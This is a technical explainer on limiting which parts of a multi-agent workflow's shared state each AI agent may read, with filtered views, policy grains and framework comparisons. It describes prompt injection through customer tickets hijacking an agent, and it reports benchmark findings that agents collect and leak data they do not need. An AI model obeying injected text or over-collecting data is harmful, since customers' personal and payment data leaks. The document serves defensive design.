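# Least-privilege read access to shared state among AI agents

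## Shared state and who may read it

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the next step and software tools carry it out. Conventional software executes fixed instructions, whereas an agent, according to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, plans a sequence of actions and runs it autonomously through tools and programming interfaces. The model receives all its information about the task as text in its context window, the input it processes at each step. Any data an agent reads therefore enters the context window and can appear in anything the agent writes afterward.

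Developers often divide one job among several agents with different instructions and tools. A shop that automates refunds might use five. Intake sorts the request, Researcher looks into the order, Writer drafts the reply, Payments returns the money and Supervisor reviews the outcome. These agents depend on one another's results. Writer, for example, cannot explain a refusal without access to that decision. So the agents work from a *shared state*, a data store that several agents in one workflow read from and write to.

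Each named field of the shared state is a *property*. Properties can be nested, as shown by a dot, so `customer.email` is the email field inside the customer record. The refund workflow has ten properties. `goal` holds the task, and `ticket.text` holds the customer's message verbatim. `customer.name`, `customer.email` and `customer.card_token` describe the customer; the token is a code that stands in for the card number. `order.total` and `order.history` give the order's amount and history. The workflow itself produces the remaining three, `research_notes`, `draft_reply` and `refund.decision`.

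### Where the state lives

The simplest form of shared state is an object in the program's memory that each step receives, changes and passes on. Many well-known agent frameworks work roughly this way. According to *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026), AutoGen, MetaGPT and others represent shared state through messages between agents or through a context that belongs to one workflow. An agent that receives the whole object reads every field, even if it has no use for most of them.

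A blackboard is a shared workspace that agents consult as needed. VIPS's *Blackboard Pattern for Multi-Agent Systems* traces the design to Hearsay-II, a 1970s speech-understanding project in which specialised programs posted partial results and a control component picked the next program to run. In the classical pattern, any participant can read everything on the board. Language-model agents now use the design again, for example in the research framework that UMass's *Terrarium Framework Documentation* describes.

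Developers keep the state in an ordinary database when the records have to outlive a single run or other software needs them. A memory service is a separate server that stores what agents have learned and usually finds entries by similarity of meaning. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) explain that whole fleets of agents end up sharing one such service because a support agent's update to a billing record, for example, may matter to a planning agent's schedule, an analytics dashboard and a compliance system's audit trail. They also explain that if the service selects entries by similarity alone, a support agent that asks about a customer can receive billing notes meant only for finance agents, because the notes match the question.

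The four forms differ in how an agent accesses the data, and a single deployment may mix them. All four raise the question of who may read which property.

### Principals, grants and enforcement

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder defined a *principal* as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as "the unit of accountability". In a multi-agent workflow, the principal is usually one agent, so the system must be able to tell agents apart. Many organisations now have the means to do so. In a 2026 survey by the security training company SANS, 74% of organisations ran agents that require their own credentials. The system must take an agent's identity from its credential, never from the agent's own claim. In MemClaw, a memory service built by Margalit and colleagues, a gateway identifies the calling agent from its credential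 and removes any agent name the caller supplied.

A *read grant* permits one principal to read one property, such as "Writer may read `customer.name`", but not to change it. A *policy* is the full set of rules the system uses to decide who may read what. The simplest policy is a list of read grants. Polymathera's *Blackboard* documents a working blackboard for agents whose access policy has three separate functions, `can_read`, `can_write` and `can_delete`. The read check takes the agent's identifier and the entry's key as inputs.

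A list has no effect until code checks it. The *enforcement point* is the code, outside the model, that checks each read and permits, filters or refuses it. An instruction to the agent such as "do not look at the card token" is not an enforcement point, because the model can already read the token and may be persuaded to ignore the instruction. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, who want companies to filter data before it reaches the context window, under the rule "The model is never the control". Experiments with another shared-memory system, *MAP-Graph* (2026), are consistent with this advice. When the researchers removed its hard permission filter, the system became more useful, but every unauthorized read that they observed went through. The average scores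 for usefulness and leakage did not reveal this failure.

Margalit and colleagues put the condition that an enforcement point must meet into a formula. Let *r* be the set of records that a retrieval returns to agent *a*, let *s* be the visibility scope attached to a record *w*, and let *G* be the policy. The retrieval is sound when

*w* ∈ *r* ⇒ auth(*a*, *s*, *G*)

The condition means that the agent receives only records that the policy entitles it to see, and any violation is a leak. It also works for single properties if *w* stands for a property and auth means "the policy contains this read grant". Because the formula tests only whether the system obeys its policy, a policy that grants every agent everything meets the condition trivially. A principle from the 1975 paper addresses whether the policy itself is any good.

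### Reading state is not calling a tool

Much of the current advice on securing agents is about which tools they may call, such as those for issuing a refund, sending a message or running a command. Tool permissions limit what an agent can do, but limiting what it can know requires separate permissions for reading state. Supervisor in the refund workflow could do its review without any tools and still copy a card token into its comments if it had read one. Payments needs permission both to call the refund tool and to read the token that the tool requires.

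The two checks also run at different times. A read check runs before the model sees the data, while a tool check runs after the model has seen the data and chosen an action, so it can only stop the action. The guidance that Help Net Security reports uses both, with a policy engine that evaluates each tool call and a filter on what retrieval returns. It identifies refusal by default at the tool layer as the most critical pattern for agent security. That may well be right for actions with large consequences, but it doesn't limit what the agent reads before it acts. The two checks are harder to separate when the tool itself reads data, as a database query does, because permission to call the tool is also permission to read whatever the query can return.

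### The principle of least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Under *least privilege*, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave the military need-to-know rule as an example. The list also includes fail-safe defaults, under which access is denied by default, and complete mediation, under which the system checks every access.

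They argued for least privilege mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors, which they assumed would happen. It also means that when someone has misused a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that held it. They wrote that the eight principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to look again at a design, not proof that it is broken.

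Half a century later, the principle still has wide support. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) summarised comments on agent security for the US standards institute NIST in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, and found broad agreement among commenters that the fundamental practices remain relevant but need adapting. Practice seems to be some way behind. Alger's *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access* (2026) takes its figure from research by the vendor Cequence Security and the analyst firm EMA. A security vendor has an interest in finding such a gap, so the number is at best a rough indication.

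Least privilege for reads of shared state can be measured by *excess grants*, which are read grants that an agent does not need for its task. A least-privilege policy has no excess grants but includes every grant that some agent does need. There are three reasons to want this for agents in particular, some stronger than others.

**Prompt injection** is text in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), crediting the idea to Greshake and others, explains that the attacker needs no contact with the agent and can simply place the text in a web page, email, document or database record that the agent will retrieve. In the refund workflow, the obvious place is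 `ticket.text`, which anyone who contacts the shop can fill in.

No current model is immune to indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which attackers broke all 13 models, with success rates per attempt from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. The organisers regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke. But an attacker who can file tickets for free can make many attempts. The newer benchmark *INFUSE* (2026) reports that an average of 19.6% of attack runs were compromised under one judging method and 15.4% under another. The two studies' rates are not directly comparable because they used different attacks and scenarios. *INFUSE* also gives little reason to expect better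 models to solve the problem, since its attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 8.4% of the time against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano.

Least privilege limits what an attacker can get through an injection, though it does not prevent the injection itself. Suppose a fraudster files a ticket about someone else's order, and hidden instructions in the message take over Researcher. With unrestricted reads, Researcher could disclose the victim's email address and card token. Giving it only the grants it needs would limit the disclosure to the goal, the fraudster's own ticket, and the order's total and history. According to Help Net Security, Rittenhouse and Johnson see the greatest risk in any agent that combines sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel to the outside. Researcher has to read untrusted content, but withholding the card token, which it does not need,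 reduces its access to sensitive data.

**Mistaken disclosure.** Agents also disclose data they should withhold even when nobody is attacking them. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that returned a flawless appointment confirmation but sent a second agent the patient's complete medical record. Half of the benchmark's 1,000 scenarios involve no attacker. The typical scenario holds 29 sensitive fields, of which the task requires 3, and the model has to pick out the right ones by itself. It often fails. Across all scenarios, sensitive data leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, against 27.2% for final outputs. The models were of the GPT-4o generation, and newer ones may leak less. Still, the case for restricting reads depends little on the exact rate. If Writer has the card token, it may include it when explaining where the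 money went, and withholding the token from Writer removes that risk.

**Irrelevant context.** The last reason to limit read access is the quality of the agent's work. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with persistent state, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that irrelevant memory can distract an agent and crowd out current evidence. A Payments agent that must return one amount to one card does not need a page of research notes and may take a wrong figure from it.

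This seems the weakest of the three arguments. The *MAP-Graph* result above is evidence against any general claim that agents do better with less data. The system became more useful without the filter, presumably because some of the withheld records would have helped. The argument holds only for data the task does not require, so it supports removing excess grants but not cutting reads for its own sake.

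### Counting excess grants in the refund workflow

The table sets out which properties each of the five agents needs to read.

| Property | Intake | Researcher | Writer | Payments | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `goal` | read | read | read | – | read |
| `ticket.text` | read | read | – | – | – |
| `customer.name` | – | – | read | – | – |
| `customer.email` | – | – | – | – | – |
| `customer.card_token` | – | – | – | read | – |
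| `order.total` | – | read | – | read | – |
| `order.history` | – | read | – | – | – |
| `research_notes` | – | – | read | – | read |
| `draft_reply` | – | – | – | – | read |
| `refund.decision` | – | – | read | read | read |
| **Needed reads** | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Five agents and ten properties make 5 × 10 = 50 possible read grants, of which the agents need 2 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 4 = 17. If the workflow hands the whole state to every agent, it in effect gives all 50 grants, and 50 − 17 = 33 of them, about two in three, are excess. If *N* is the set of needed grants and *G* is the set that a policy gives, the excess grants are those in *G* but not in *N*. The missing grants are those in *N* but not in *G*, and an agent that lacks one cannot finish its work.

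Some of the 33 excess grants matter more than others. Letting Payments read `goal` is unnecessary but probably harmless. But 13 of the grants cover the customer's name, email address or card token, and four of those would show the token to agents that have no part in moving money. Some of the blanks in the table protect the reading agent more than the data. Payments has no grant for `ticket.text`, so a stranger's message never goes directly to the one agent that can issue a refund.

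The row for `customer.email` is empty, although the customer does get an email. A short function with no language model in it takes the finished reply and the address from the state and passes both to the mail server. The function needs access to the address, but it is not one of the five agents, and no wording in a ticket can make it send the address anywhere else. All five possible grants for this property are therefore excess, and the workflow runs the same without them.

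## Property-level policies and filtered views

An enforcement point can apply the refund workflow's 17 needed grants only if it can control access to each property separately, which many systems can't do. The *grain* of a system, the smallest unit of data it can grant or withhold, limits how far a policy can reduce excess grants. If the grain is the customer record, no policy can give Writer the customer's name without also giving it the card token.

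### Four grain sizes

The coarsest unit of read access is the whole state. EvoFabric's *Statement Status* describes a framework in which each node (one step of the workflow, often one agent) receives the complete state as input. A whole-state policy can only give an agent all of the state or none of it. Each of the five refund agents needs at least one property, so each gets all ten.

A *record* is a group of properties under one name, such as `customer` or `order`. AWS guidance controls access at a similar level, restricting each principal to the memory namespaces, or named partitions, that its task requires. The refund state has seven records if `goal`, `research_notes` and `draft_reply` each count as one. If the policy gives each agent every record in which it needs at least one property, the agents read 22 properties between them. That is 5 more than they need, a large improvement on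 33 excess grants. Writer can still read the email address and the card token unnecessarily, and Payments can read the name, the email address and the order history.

A property-level policy removes all five, but it cannot express *when* an agent may read something. Payments could read the token in every run, including runs where the shop refuses the refund.

The most fine-grained of the four levels adds a condition on a value, such as "Payments may read `customer.card_token` if `refund.decision` is `approved`". Using rules that test attributes of the reader, the data or the situation is called attribute-based access control (ABAC). Zep's *Securing Agent Memory with ABAC* describes a commercial version for agent memory, in which a policy allows or denies reads based on metadata about each stored item's source.

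| Grain | Rules | Property reads | Excess | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 5 | 50 | 33 | Any difference between participating agents |
| Record | 16 | 22 | 5 | The name without the card token |
| Property | 17 | 17 | 0 | The token only after approval |
| Property with condition | 17, one conditional | 16 or 17 | 0 | A limit on what the text inside a property reveals |

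A conditional read can reveal information about the value that its rule tests. If Supervisor may read `order.history` only when `order.total` exceeds $500, it can infer from a visible history that the total is above $500, even though it has no grant to read the total. A condition is also only as reliable as the writer of the property it tests. If an injected instruction can make some agent write `approved` into `refund.decision`, that instruction also gives access to the token that the condition protects.

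### Building the view

A *filtered view* is the copy of the state that an agent receives, holding only the properties it may read. The enforcement point builds a new one before each of the agent's turns:

1. Identify the agent from its credential.
2. Load the agent's permitted paths, where a path is a property's full name, such as `customer.name`.
3. Copy the value at each permitted path into a new, empty object, and recreate the enclosing records where necessary.
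4. Build the prompt from that object and from no other part of the state.

The third step must copy values, because in many programming languages assigning a nested object to a new name creates a second reference to the same object. Code that then deletes the card token from the "view" also deletes it from the shared state. In the last step, a prompt template that mentions `state.customer` instead of `view.customer` bypasses the filter without causing an error.

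To define the view formally, let the state *S* be a set of pairs (*p*, *v*), each with the path and value of one property. Let *G*ₐ be the set of paths in agent *a*'s read grants. Write *g* ⊑ *p* if *g* is the same path as *p* or the path of a record that contains *p*, so that `customer` ⊑ `customer.name`. The view is

*V*(*a*, *S*) = {(*p*, *v*) ∈ *S* : *g* ⊑ *p* for some *g* ∈ *G*ₐ}

The comparison must work on whole path segments, because a string-prefix test would treat `customer_notes` as part of `customer`.

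Under this definition, two states that differ only in properties outside *a*'s grants produce the same view and therefore the same prompt. An injected instruction cannot extract a restricted value from the prompt, because that value did not influence it. This guarantee holds only if the agent has no other route to the state and no permitted property repeats the restricted value.

Here is the refund state just before Writer's turn, with `draft_reply` still missing because Writer has yet to produce it:

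```json
{
  "goal": "Resolve refund request 4471",
  "ticket": {"text": "The kettle arrived cracked."},
  "customer": {
    "name": "Dana Reyes",
    "email": "dana@example.com",
    "card_token": "tok_7f3a"
  },
  "order": {"total": 84.00, "history": ["toaster", "kettle"]},
  "research_notes": "Delivered 3 May. First refund request.",
  "refund": {"decision": "approved"}
}
```

Writer's grants are `goal`, `customer.name`, `research_notes` and `refund.decision`. The algorithm copies those four values and produces this view:

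```json
{
  "goal": "Resolve refund request 4471",
  "customer": {"name": "Dana Reyes"},
  "research_notes": "Delivered 3 May. First refund request.",
  "refund": {"decision": "approved"}
}
```

The `ticket` and `order` records are gone, and `customer` now has only one field. Writer can still address Dana by name and explain the decision.

This procedure prevents a failure that web developers already know. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, ranked "broken object property level authorization" third on its 2023 list of risks for application programming interfaces (APIs). As Wallarm's *API3:2023 Broken Object Property Level Authorization* explains, a user who may see some properties of an object should not automatically get the others. *API 03:2023* describes a typical case in which the server returns the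 full object and relies on the app on the user's device to hide the restricted fields. An attacker can call the server directly and read everything. Telling an agent to ignore the card token fails in the same way, because the agent still receives the token.

The OWASP entry also covers writes. According to Barracuda's *OWASP Top 10 API security risks* (2023), it merges two entries from the 2019 list, excessive data exposure, which concerns reads, and mass assignment, in which an attacker changes properties that the server should have protected. A system that filters an agent's view therefore also needs to limit what the agent can write back.

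### Read and write lists in cycgraph

The workflow engine cycgraph follows the algorithm closely. As cycgraph's *Security* describes, each agent has a list of `read_keys` and a list of `write_keys`. For Writer, they would be:

```js
permissions: {
  read_keys: ['goal', 'customer.name',
              'research_notes', 'refund.decision'],
  write_keys: ['draft_reply']
}
```

Dots in `read_keys` select single fields of a nested object, and every key outside the list comes back as `undefined`. According to cycgraph's *Agents*, the engine first loads the agent's configuration, then filters the shared memory by `read_keys` and puts the goal, the constraints and the filtered view into the prompt. It checks write permissions after the model runs. Each agent also has its own conversation, which other agents do not see and the engine discards when the agent finishes.

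Keys that begin with an underscore belong to the engine, which uses one of them to record which data came from outside sources. The engine leaves these keys out of every view, even for an agent with a `*` grant.

The documented design does not quite match the table of needed reads. cycgraph's *Workflow State* lists `goal` as a field separate from the memory that the engine filters into views, and the engine puts the goal into every agent's prompt. Payments would therefore receive `goal` even without a grant for it. This is harmless if the goal is something like "Resolve refund request 4471", but Payments would also see the customer's name and complaint if a developer included them in the goal.

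The security page puts `read_keys` in the agent's configuration, but cycgraph's *Graphs & Nodes* also puts them on the node that runs the agent, and according to the page on workflow state, the node's list controls the view. If the lists differ, a reviewer who checks only the agent's configuration could approve a policy that the engine does not apply. Which list the engine applies needs testing before anyone relies on `read_keys`.

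Writes go through two checks. When the model has finished, the agent executor compares every key the agent wrote with the agent's `write_keys` and throws an error if one isn't listed. Before any change reaches the state, the graph runner also compares it with the node's `write_keys`, to catch changes that other code constructed without going through the agent executor.

The second check, however, skips underscore keys because it treats them as trusted data from the engine, so only the agent executor stops an agent from writing one. On this description, a change containing an underscore key would pass if it reached the graph runner by another route. That gap seems minor while only the engine's own code produces such changes, but a plug-in could make it more serious.

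Some frameworks have a state policy that does not limit reads. datallmhub's *State policy* describes rules for which keys an agent may write, alongside separate rules for tools and costs, but the state policy does not cover reading.

### Are LangGraph's input schemas a security boundary?

LangGraph, a LangChain library for building agent workflows, has a feature that looks much like `read_keys`. LangGraph stores state in *channels*, one for each top-level key, and a developer can give a node an *input schema*, a type declaration that lists the channels the node takes. The schema is an optional argument to `add_node` and defaults to the graph's full state schema, according to a comment in LangGraph's source code. Type annotations on the node's function can apparently narrow this default, based on a warning in a LangChain commit note that such annotations may leave out fields.

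The schema does filter data at run time. A guide on Mintlify shows a node that declares only `messages` and receives only `messages`, although the state also contains a user ID and metadata. The guide lists the benefits as clearer function signatures, less coupling between nodes and easier testing. In *Enhanced state management & retries in LangGraph Python*, LangChain similarly introduced the feature as a way to organise state.

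There are several reasons not to treat this design as a security boundary. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, a node can write to any channel, including those outside its input schema. Schemas also do not hide channels from streaming by default, so an application that streams the state to a browser may display a private channel there. Finally, a schema selects whole channels, so the safe way to give Writer the name without the token is to store them in separate channels.

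The main weakness is that the developer who writes a node usually also declares its input, and no separate policy prevents that developer from adding `card_token` to the declaration. A model cannot edit the schema, however, so the limit holds against prompt injection as long as the node builds its prompt only from its declared input. LangGraph's schemas are thus a convenient way to do the copying step of the algorithm. To make them part of an enforcement point, a team would have to generate them from a policy that someone other than the node's author controls.

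In *Handling sensitive data in LangGraph's shared State (Found an interesting paper)*, yagobski asked other LangGraph users how they keep personal data away from nodes that should not see it. One reply recommended adapter functions that pass each node only the fields it requires. Later in the thread, a participant said they mostly rely on system prompts for now, but acknowledged that an attacker can bypass them.

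### Refusing a request or trimming the answer

A filtered view returns only the data the agent may read. The alternative is to refuse a whole request if any part of it lies outside the agent's permissions. SQL databases have long offered both.

*Column privileges* refuse. In PostgreSQL, an administrator could store the refund state as a table and limit Writer to four columns:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (goal, customer_name, research_notes, refund_decision)
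  ON refund_state TO writer;
```

If Writer then asks for all columns with `SELECT *`, the database rejects the query and returns nothing. A database *view* trims instead. It is a stored query that users can read like a table:

```sql
CREATE VIEW writer_view AS
  SELECT goal, customer_name, research_notes, refund_decision
  FROM refund_state;
GRANT SELECT ON writer_view TO writer;
```

`SELECT *` on this view returns the four columns. By default, PostgreSQL checks access to the underlying table against the privileges of the view's owner, so Writer needs no privileges on the table. A view can also contain a condition, which gives the finest of the four grains. For example, a view for Payments could include the card token only in rows where the refund decision is `approved`.

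Both mechanisms protect the data even if an agent writes its own SQL, because the database checks the query however it is worded. But each agent needs its own database account. If all five agents connect through one account, the database cannot distinguish Writer from Payments.

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents an access control framework for agents that refuses requests in one setting and trims what the agent sees in another. Applications arrange their resources in trees. A calendar, for example, has years that contain months, which contain days. A permission pairs a part of the tree with an action, such as `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with `read`. Permission for a parent covers all its children, including any that the application adds later.

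When an agent calls an API, AC4A intercepts the call. The application's developer writes a *permission function* that translates the call and its arguments into the permissions the call needs. AC4A subtracts the permissions the agent holds and allows the call only if nothing remains. For example, suppose an agent with permission only for January requests all events from 1 January to 15 February. If the permission function rounds to whole months, the call needs permission for both January and February, so AC4A refuses the entire call, including the part for January. The user's dashboard shows which permission is missing.

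AC4A trims the page for an agent that works through a web browser. A configuration file links page elements to resources, and the framework covers any elements outside the agent's permissions with dark boxes before the agent sees the page. Both settings use the same permissions.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated the framework in two case studies. In the first, an agent could play tic-tac-toe freely but needed permission to see or delete the game history. Read permission let it list past games, but it could delete them only after the user added write permission. In the second, the agent's task was to book a flight using Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. Permission to read the calendar for June 2026 did not let the agent read July or add an event on 29 June. Permission to search flights did not let it book one, and permission to book a particular flight did not give it access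 to the credit card.

In these demonstrations of the mechanism, the researchers triggered the forbidden requests by hand, and they report no rates for wrongful refusals or missed violations. The result also depends on the permission function, which AC4A cannot verify. If the function returns only January for a call that also reads into February, AC4A checks permission only for January and the agent gets data from both months. Conditions on values are also awkward. To allow purchases below $200, a developer would have to model "checkout" and "checkout under 200 USD" as separate resources.

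The choice between refusing and trimming depends mostly on whether the agent starts the read. In the refund workflow, the engine gives each agent its data at the start of a turn, so there is no request to refuse and trimming makes more sense. Refusal works better when an agent queries a store itself, because an explicit error is easier to diagnose than a missing column.

### Hard cases

The algorithm is simple while every grant names one property that holds one plain value. Real policies and real data are less tidy.

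An administrator might want to give an agent the whole `customer` record except the card token. With grants alone, as in cycgraph's `read_keys`, the administrator has to list the other properties, which are the name and the email address. AC4A doesn't allow exceptions either, because permission for a parent always includes its children. In a policy language with denials, the administrator can grant `customer` and deny `customer.card_token`, but both rules then apply to the token and conflict.

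The usual resolution is *deny-overrides*, under which any matching deny beats every matching allow. If *D*ₐ is the set of paths denied to agent *a*, a property *p* belongs in the view when some *g* ∈ *G*ₐ satisfies *g* ⊑ *p* and no *d* ∈ *D*ₐ satisfies *d* ⊑ *p*. The filter has to run this test on every property. If it finds the grant on `customer` and copies the whole record, it never applies the rule about the token. Under deny-overrides, allowing `customer.name` also has no effect if the policy denies `customer`, because that deny covers the name too.

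Some systems accept an exception to a broader grant but don't enforce it. In PostgreSQL, if an administrator grants `SELECT` on a whole table and then revokes it for one column, the revocation has no effect because the table-wide privilege still covers that column.

**Lists of objects.** The example above reduced `order.history` to two product names, but a real one would be a list of orders, each with a date, a product, an amount and perhaps a delivery address. Plain dot paths offer no obvious way to select the product and date of every order. A path with an index, such as `order.history[0].product`, covers only one order, and the order at that index may change. The policy language needs a marker for "each element", as in `order.history[].product`.

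Choosing *which* orders an agent sees is a separate problem, because it requires a condition on each element. Removing elements can also shift the positions of the rest. If Researcher sees orders 1, 3 and 4 and recommends a refund for "the third order", it means order 4, but the third order in the full list is order 3. Identifying orders by stable numbers avoids this confusion. Another solution is to run the agent once for each element and give it only that element. LangGraph supports this with `Send`, which can start several runs of the same node, each with its own input in place of the shared state.

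**Renamed properties.** Path-based rules stop matching when a property is renamed, for example from `customer.card_token` to `customer.payment_token`. If a grant stops matching, Payments stops working and someone soon notices. If a denial stops matching, the error may go unnoticed, because an agent with a grant on `customer` starts to receive the token under its new name. Checking at startup that every path in the policy exists in the state's schema catches both errors.

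Renaming a key in LangGraph drops its saved value in existing threads, so a refund that was waiting for approval during the update could resume without its token even if the policy is correct. A key's contents can also change while its name stays the same. If Researcher starts putting delivery addresses into `research_notes`, every agent with a grant for the notes can read the addresses too, and the startup check doesn't detect the change.

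**Missing and redacted values.** In cycgraph, a property the agent may not read and one that does not exist are both `undefined`. If Writer finds no `refund.decision`, the shop may not have decided yet, or an administrator may have forgotten to grant access. A placeholder removes this ambiguity. An answer in the forum thread *Hiding parts of input on Langsmith, when using LangGraph platform* suggests overwriting sensitive fields with `[REDACTED]` to keep them out of LangGraph's execution records. But a placeholder in an agent's view reveals that a value exists, and for a property such as `customer.fraud_flag`, that may be what the policy is meant to hide. Omitting the property and recording the reason in a log outside the model seems the better default, because developers can then tell a withheld property from a missing one without revealing the difference to the agent.

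Both approaches can damage the state when an agent writes back what it has read. Suppose the shop allows Writer to correct the spelling of a customer's name. Writer sees `{"name": "Dana Reyes"}` and returns the record with the new spelling. In LangGraph, a node's update replaces the channel's previous value by default, so if `customer` is a single channel, the correction erases the email address and the card token. If the view had placeholders, the correction would overwrite both values with `[REDACTED]`. A system that filters reads by property should also apply writes by property, so that a change to `customer.name` changes only the name.

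Free text can expose properties that the policy withholds. A customer may well write, "I'm Dana, please answer at dana@example.com". Intake and Researcher can then read the address because they both have grants for `ticket.text`, even though neither has one for `customer.email`. The filter follows the policy correctly, but it compares paths and does not examine what the text contains.

A program can search the text for patterns before it enters the view. LangChain's *Custom stream channels* gives a customer-support example that removes email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and similar data from events on their way to the browser, and the same technique could run while the enforcement point builds a view. It works for data with a regular format but will miss a description such as "the same address as my sister's, the blue house by the station", so a grant to read free text is best understood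 as a grant to read anything its author might have put there.

### The cost of fine grain

Someone has to write, review and update each additional rule. In the refund workflow, the record-level policy has 16 rules and the property-level policy has 17, because most agents need only one property from each record. The gap grows when agents need many properties from the same record. If 20 agents each need 30 of a customer record's 40 fields, the property-level policy has 600 rules for them and the record-level policy has 20.

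Maintaining policies probably takes more work than writing them. A new property or a change in an agent's task can make an existing policy too permissive or too restrictive. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and updating the mappings to be AC4A's most significant practical limitation, and warn that errors can block legitimate access as well as permit unauthorized access. Their configurations for web pages are especially fragile because a website's owner can change the page at any time.

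Much of this work is unnecessary if the structure of the state matches the policy. In the refund workflow, moving `card_token` out of `customer` into its own record reduces the record-level policy's excess grants from five to two, and the policy still has 16 rules. If the email address also gets its own record, the only remaining excess grant lets Payments read the order history. The cycgraph documentation also recommends a flat state, but because deeply nested objects are harder to debug.

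Property rules are worth the overhead for records that mix data of different sensitivity and are hard to split, perhaps because other software depends on their structure. For a record whose fields are all equally harmless, a single record-level grant has less overhead, and the few excess permissions it gives do little damage. However, the grant also covers any field a developer adds later, so the team has to review it whenever the record gains a field.

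## Working out which properties an agent needs

A filtered view hides unneeded properties only if the list of grants leaves them out. For the refund workflow, a developer could write the table of 17 needed reads by thinking about each agent's job. This gets harder as the number of agents and properties grows, and it gives the developer no way to check the result. A team can instead derive the list from the workflow's design, mine it from logs, compute it for each task, or start with a few grants and let the agent request more during the run. Each method depends on how the team defines "needed".

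### A test for need

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how much unnecessary data agents collect, provides a usable test. An item belongs to a task's minimum scope only if the agent cannot complete the task correctly without it. Items that would only help with confirmation or context are excluded.

A set of properties is *sufficient* for a read grant if the agent can do its job correctly when it can read only those properties. A sufficient set is *minimal* if removing any one property makes it insufficient. Developers can test for minimality by running the agent on sample tasks with one property hidden at a time.

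Zhang and colleagues want the workflow's owner, not the agent, to set the scope with a data steward, privacy reviewer or domain expert. Their measurements support this. They gave ten agents 1,182 synthetic tasks from fields such as healthcare and finance. No attacker was involved, and every task could be completed within the minimum scope. In one task, the agent must report two laboratory values. It can request `fields="glucose, hba1c"`, which is enough, or `fields="*"`, which also returns the patient's national identity number and home address.

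All ten agents took data they did not need. The share of tasks in which they did so ranged from 6.77% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4, with GPT-5.1 at 20.56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48.22%. The researchers put something unnecessary within reach in every task, so these rates do not estimate how often this happens at work. Requesting too many fields is only one of the seven kinds of over-collection that the rates combine, which also include opening unrelated files or outdated records.

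Greater capability didn't help within this group, though newer models may do better. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to take more unnecessary data (a rank correlation of 0.82), although GPT-5.1 completed the second-most tasks and took far less than either Claude model. A system prompt that listed the protected categories of data lowered the rate by 4 to 13 percentage points in the five agents that received it, but each agent's rate stayed above half its original level.

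### Reading the workflow's design

The first source of evidence is the workflow itself. The inputs are the workflow graph, the prompt templates and any code that passes state to tools. The output is a list, for each agent, of the paths that its prompt and tools refer to. Researcher's template might look like this:

```
Task: {goal}
Customer's message: {ticket.text}
Amount paid: {order.total}
Earlier orders: {order.history}
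Find out what happened and write notes for the refund decision.
```

A short script can extract the four placeholders, which are exactly the properties Researcher needs to read. The graph provides a cross-check. `research_notes` is Researcher's own output, and `draft_reply` and `refund.decision` come later in the workflow, so none of the three can be an input on a first pass. If the graph had a loop that let Supervisor return a case, Researcher might well need its earlier notes.

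This method takes little effort and works before the first run, but it finds the properties the design mentions, which may be more or fewer than the agent needs. A placeholder left over from debugging becomes an excess grant. A template that inserts the whole `{customer}` object seems to need the name, the email address and the card token, even if the prompt only uses the name. Developers should apply the removal test to every path the script finds.

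The opposite error occurs when the model chooses its reads during the run. If Researcher has a tool that fetches any property by name, the template doesn't show which names it will request. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to systems that fix an agent's permitted sequence of tool calls before deployment, because they adapt poorly to unforeseen behaviour. The paper proposes learning from past runs.

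### Mining logs of past runs

Log mining takes records of which agent read which property in each run, and returns the properties that each agent has used. The logs must record individual reads. If the workflow hands Researcher the whole state, the log shows ten reads in every run and no information about need. If the prompt template selects the properties, the log merely repeats the template. Mining adds something only where the agent chooses, so suppose that Researcher gets a `read_state` tool for a trial period and has to fetch each property by name. A hundred runs might produce these counts:

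| Property | Runs in which Researcher read it |
|---|---|
| `goal` | 100 |
| `ticket.text` | 100 |
| `order.total` | 96 |
| `order.history` | 88 |
| `customer.email` | 1 |
| The other five | 0 |

The first four rows agree with the template. A person should review the run that contains the single read of `customer.email`. The agent may have been collecting data it had no use for, as the agents in PrivacyPeek did, or following a hidden instruction in the ticket. In either case, the team should leave the read out of the policy, since a policy mined without review would make the mistaken access permanent.

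But suppose the read had a good reason. The ticket came from an unfamiliar address, and Researcher wanted to compare it with the one on file before recommending a refund. The team then has three options, with these results over 100 similar runs:

| Option | Runs in which Researcher sees the address | Runs that wait or stop | What a malicious ticket could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the grant | 100 | 0 | The address, in any run |
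| Drop it | 0 | 1 stops | No address |
| Grant on request | 1 | 1 waits for approval | The address, if the request succeeds |

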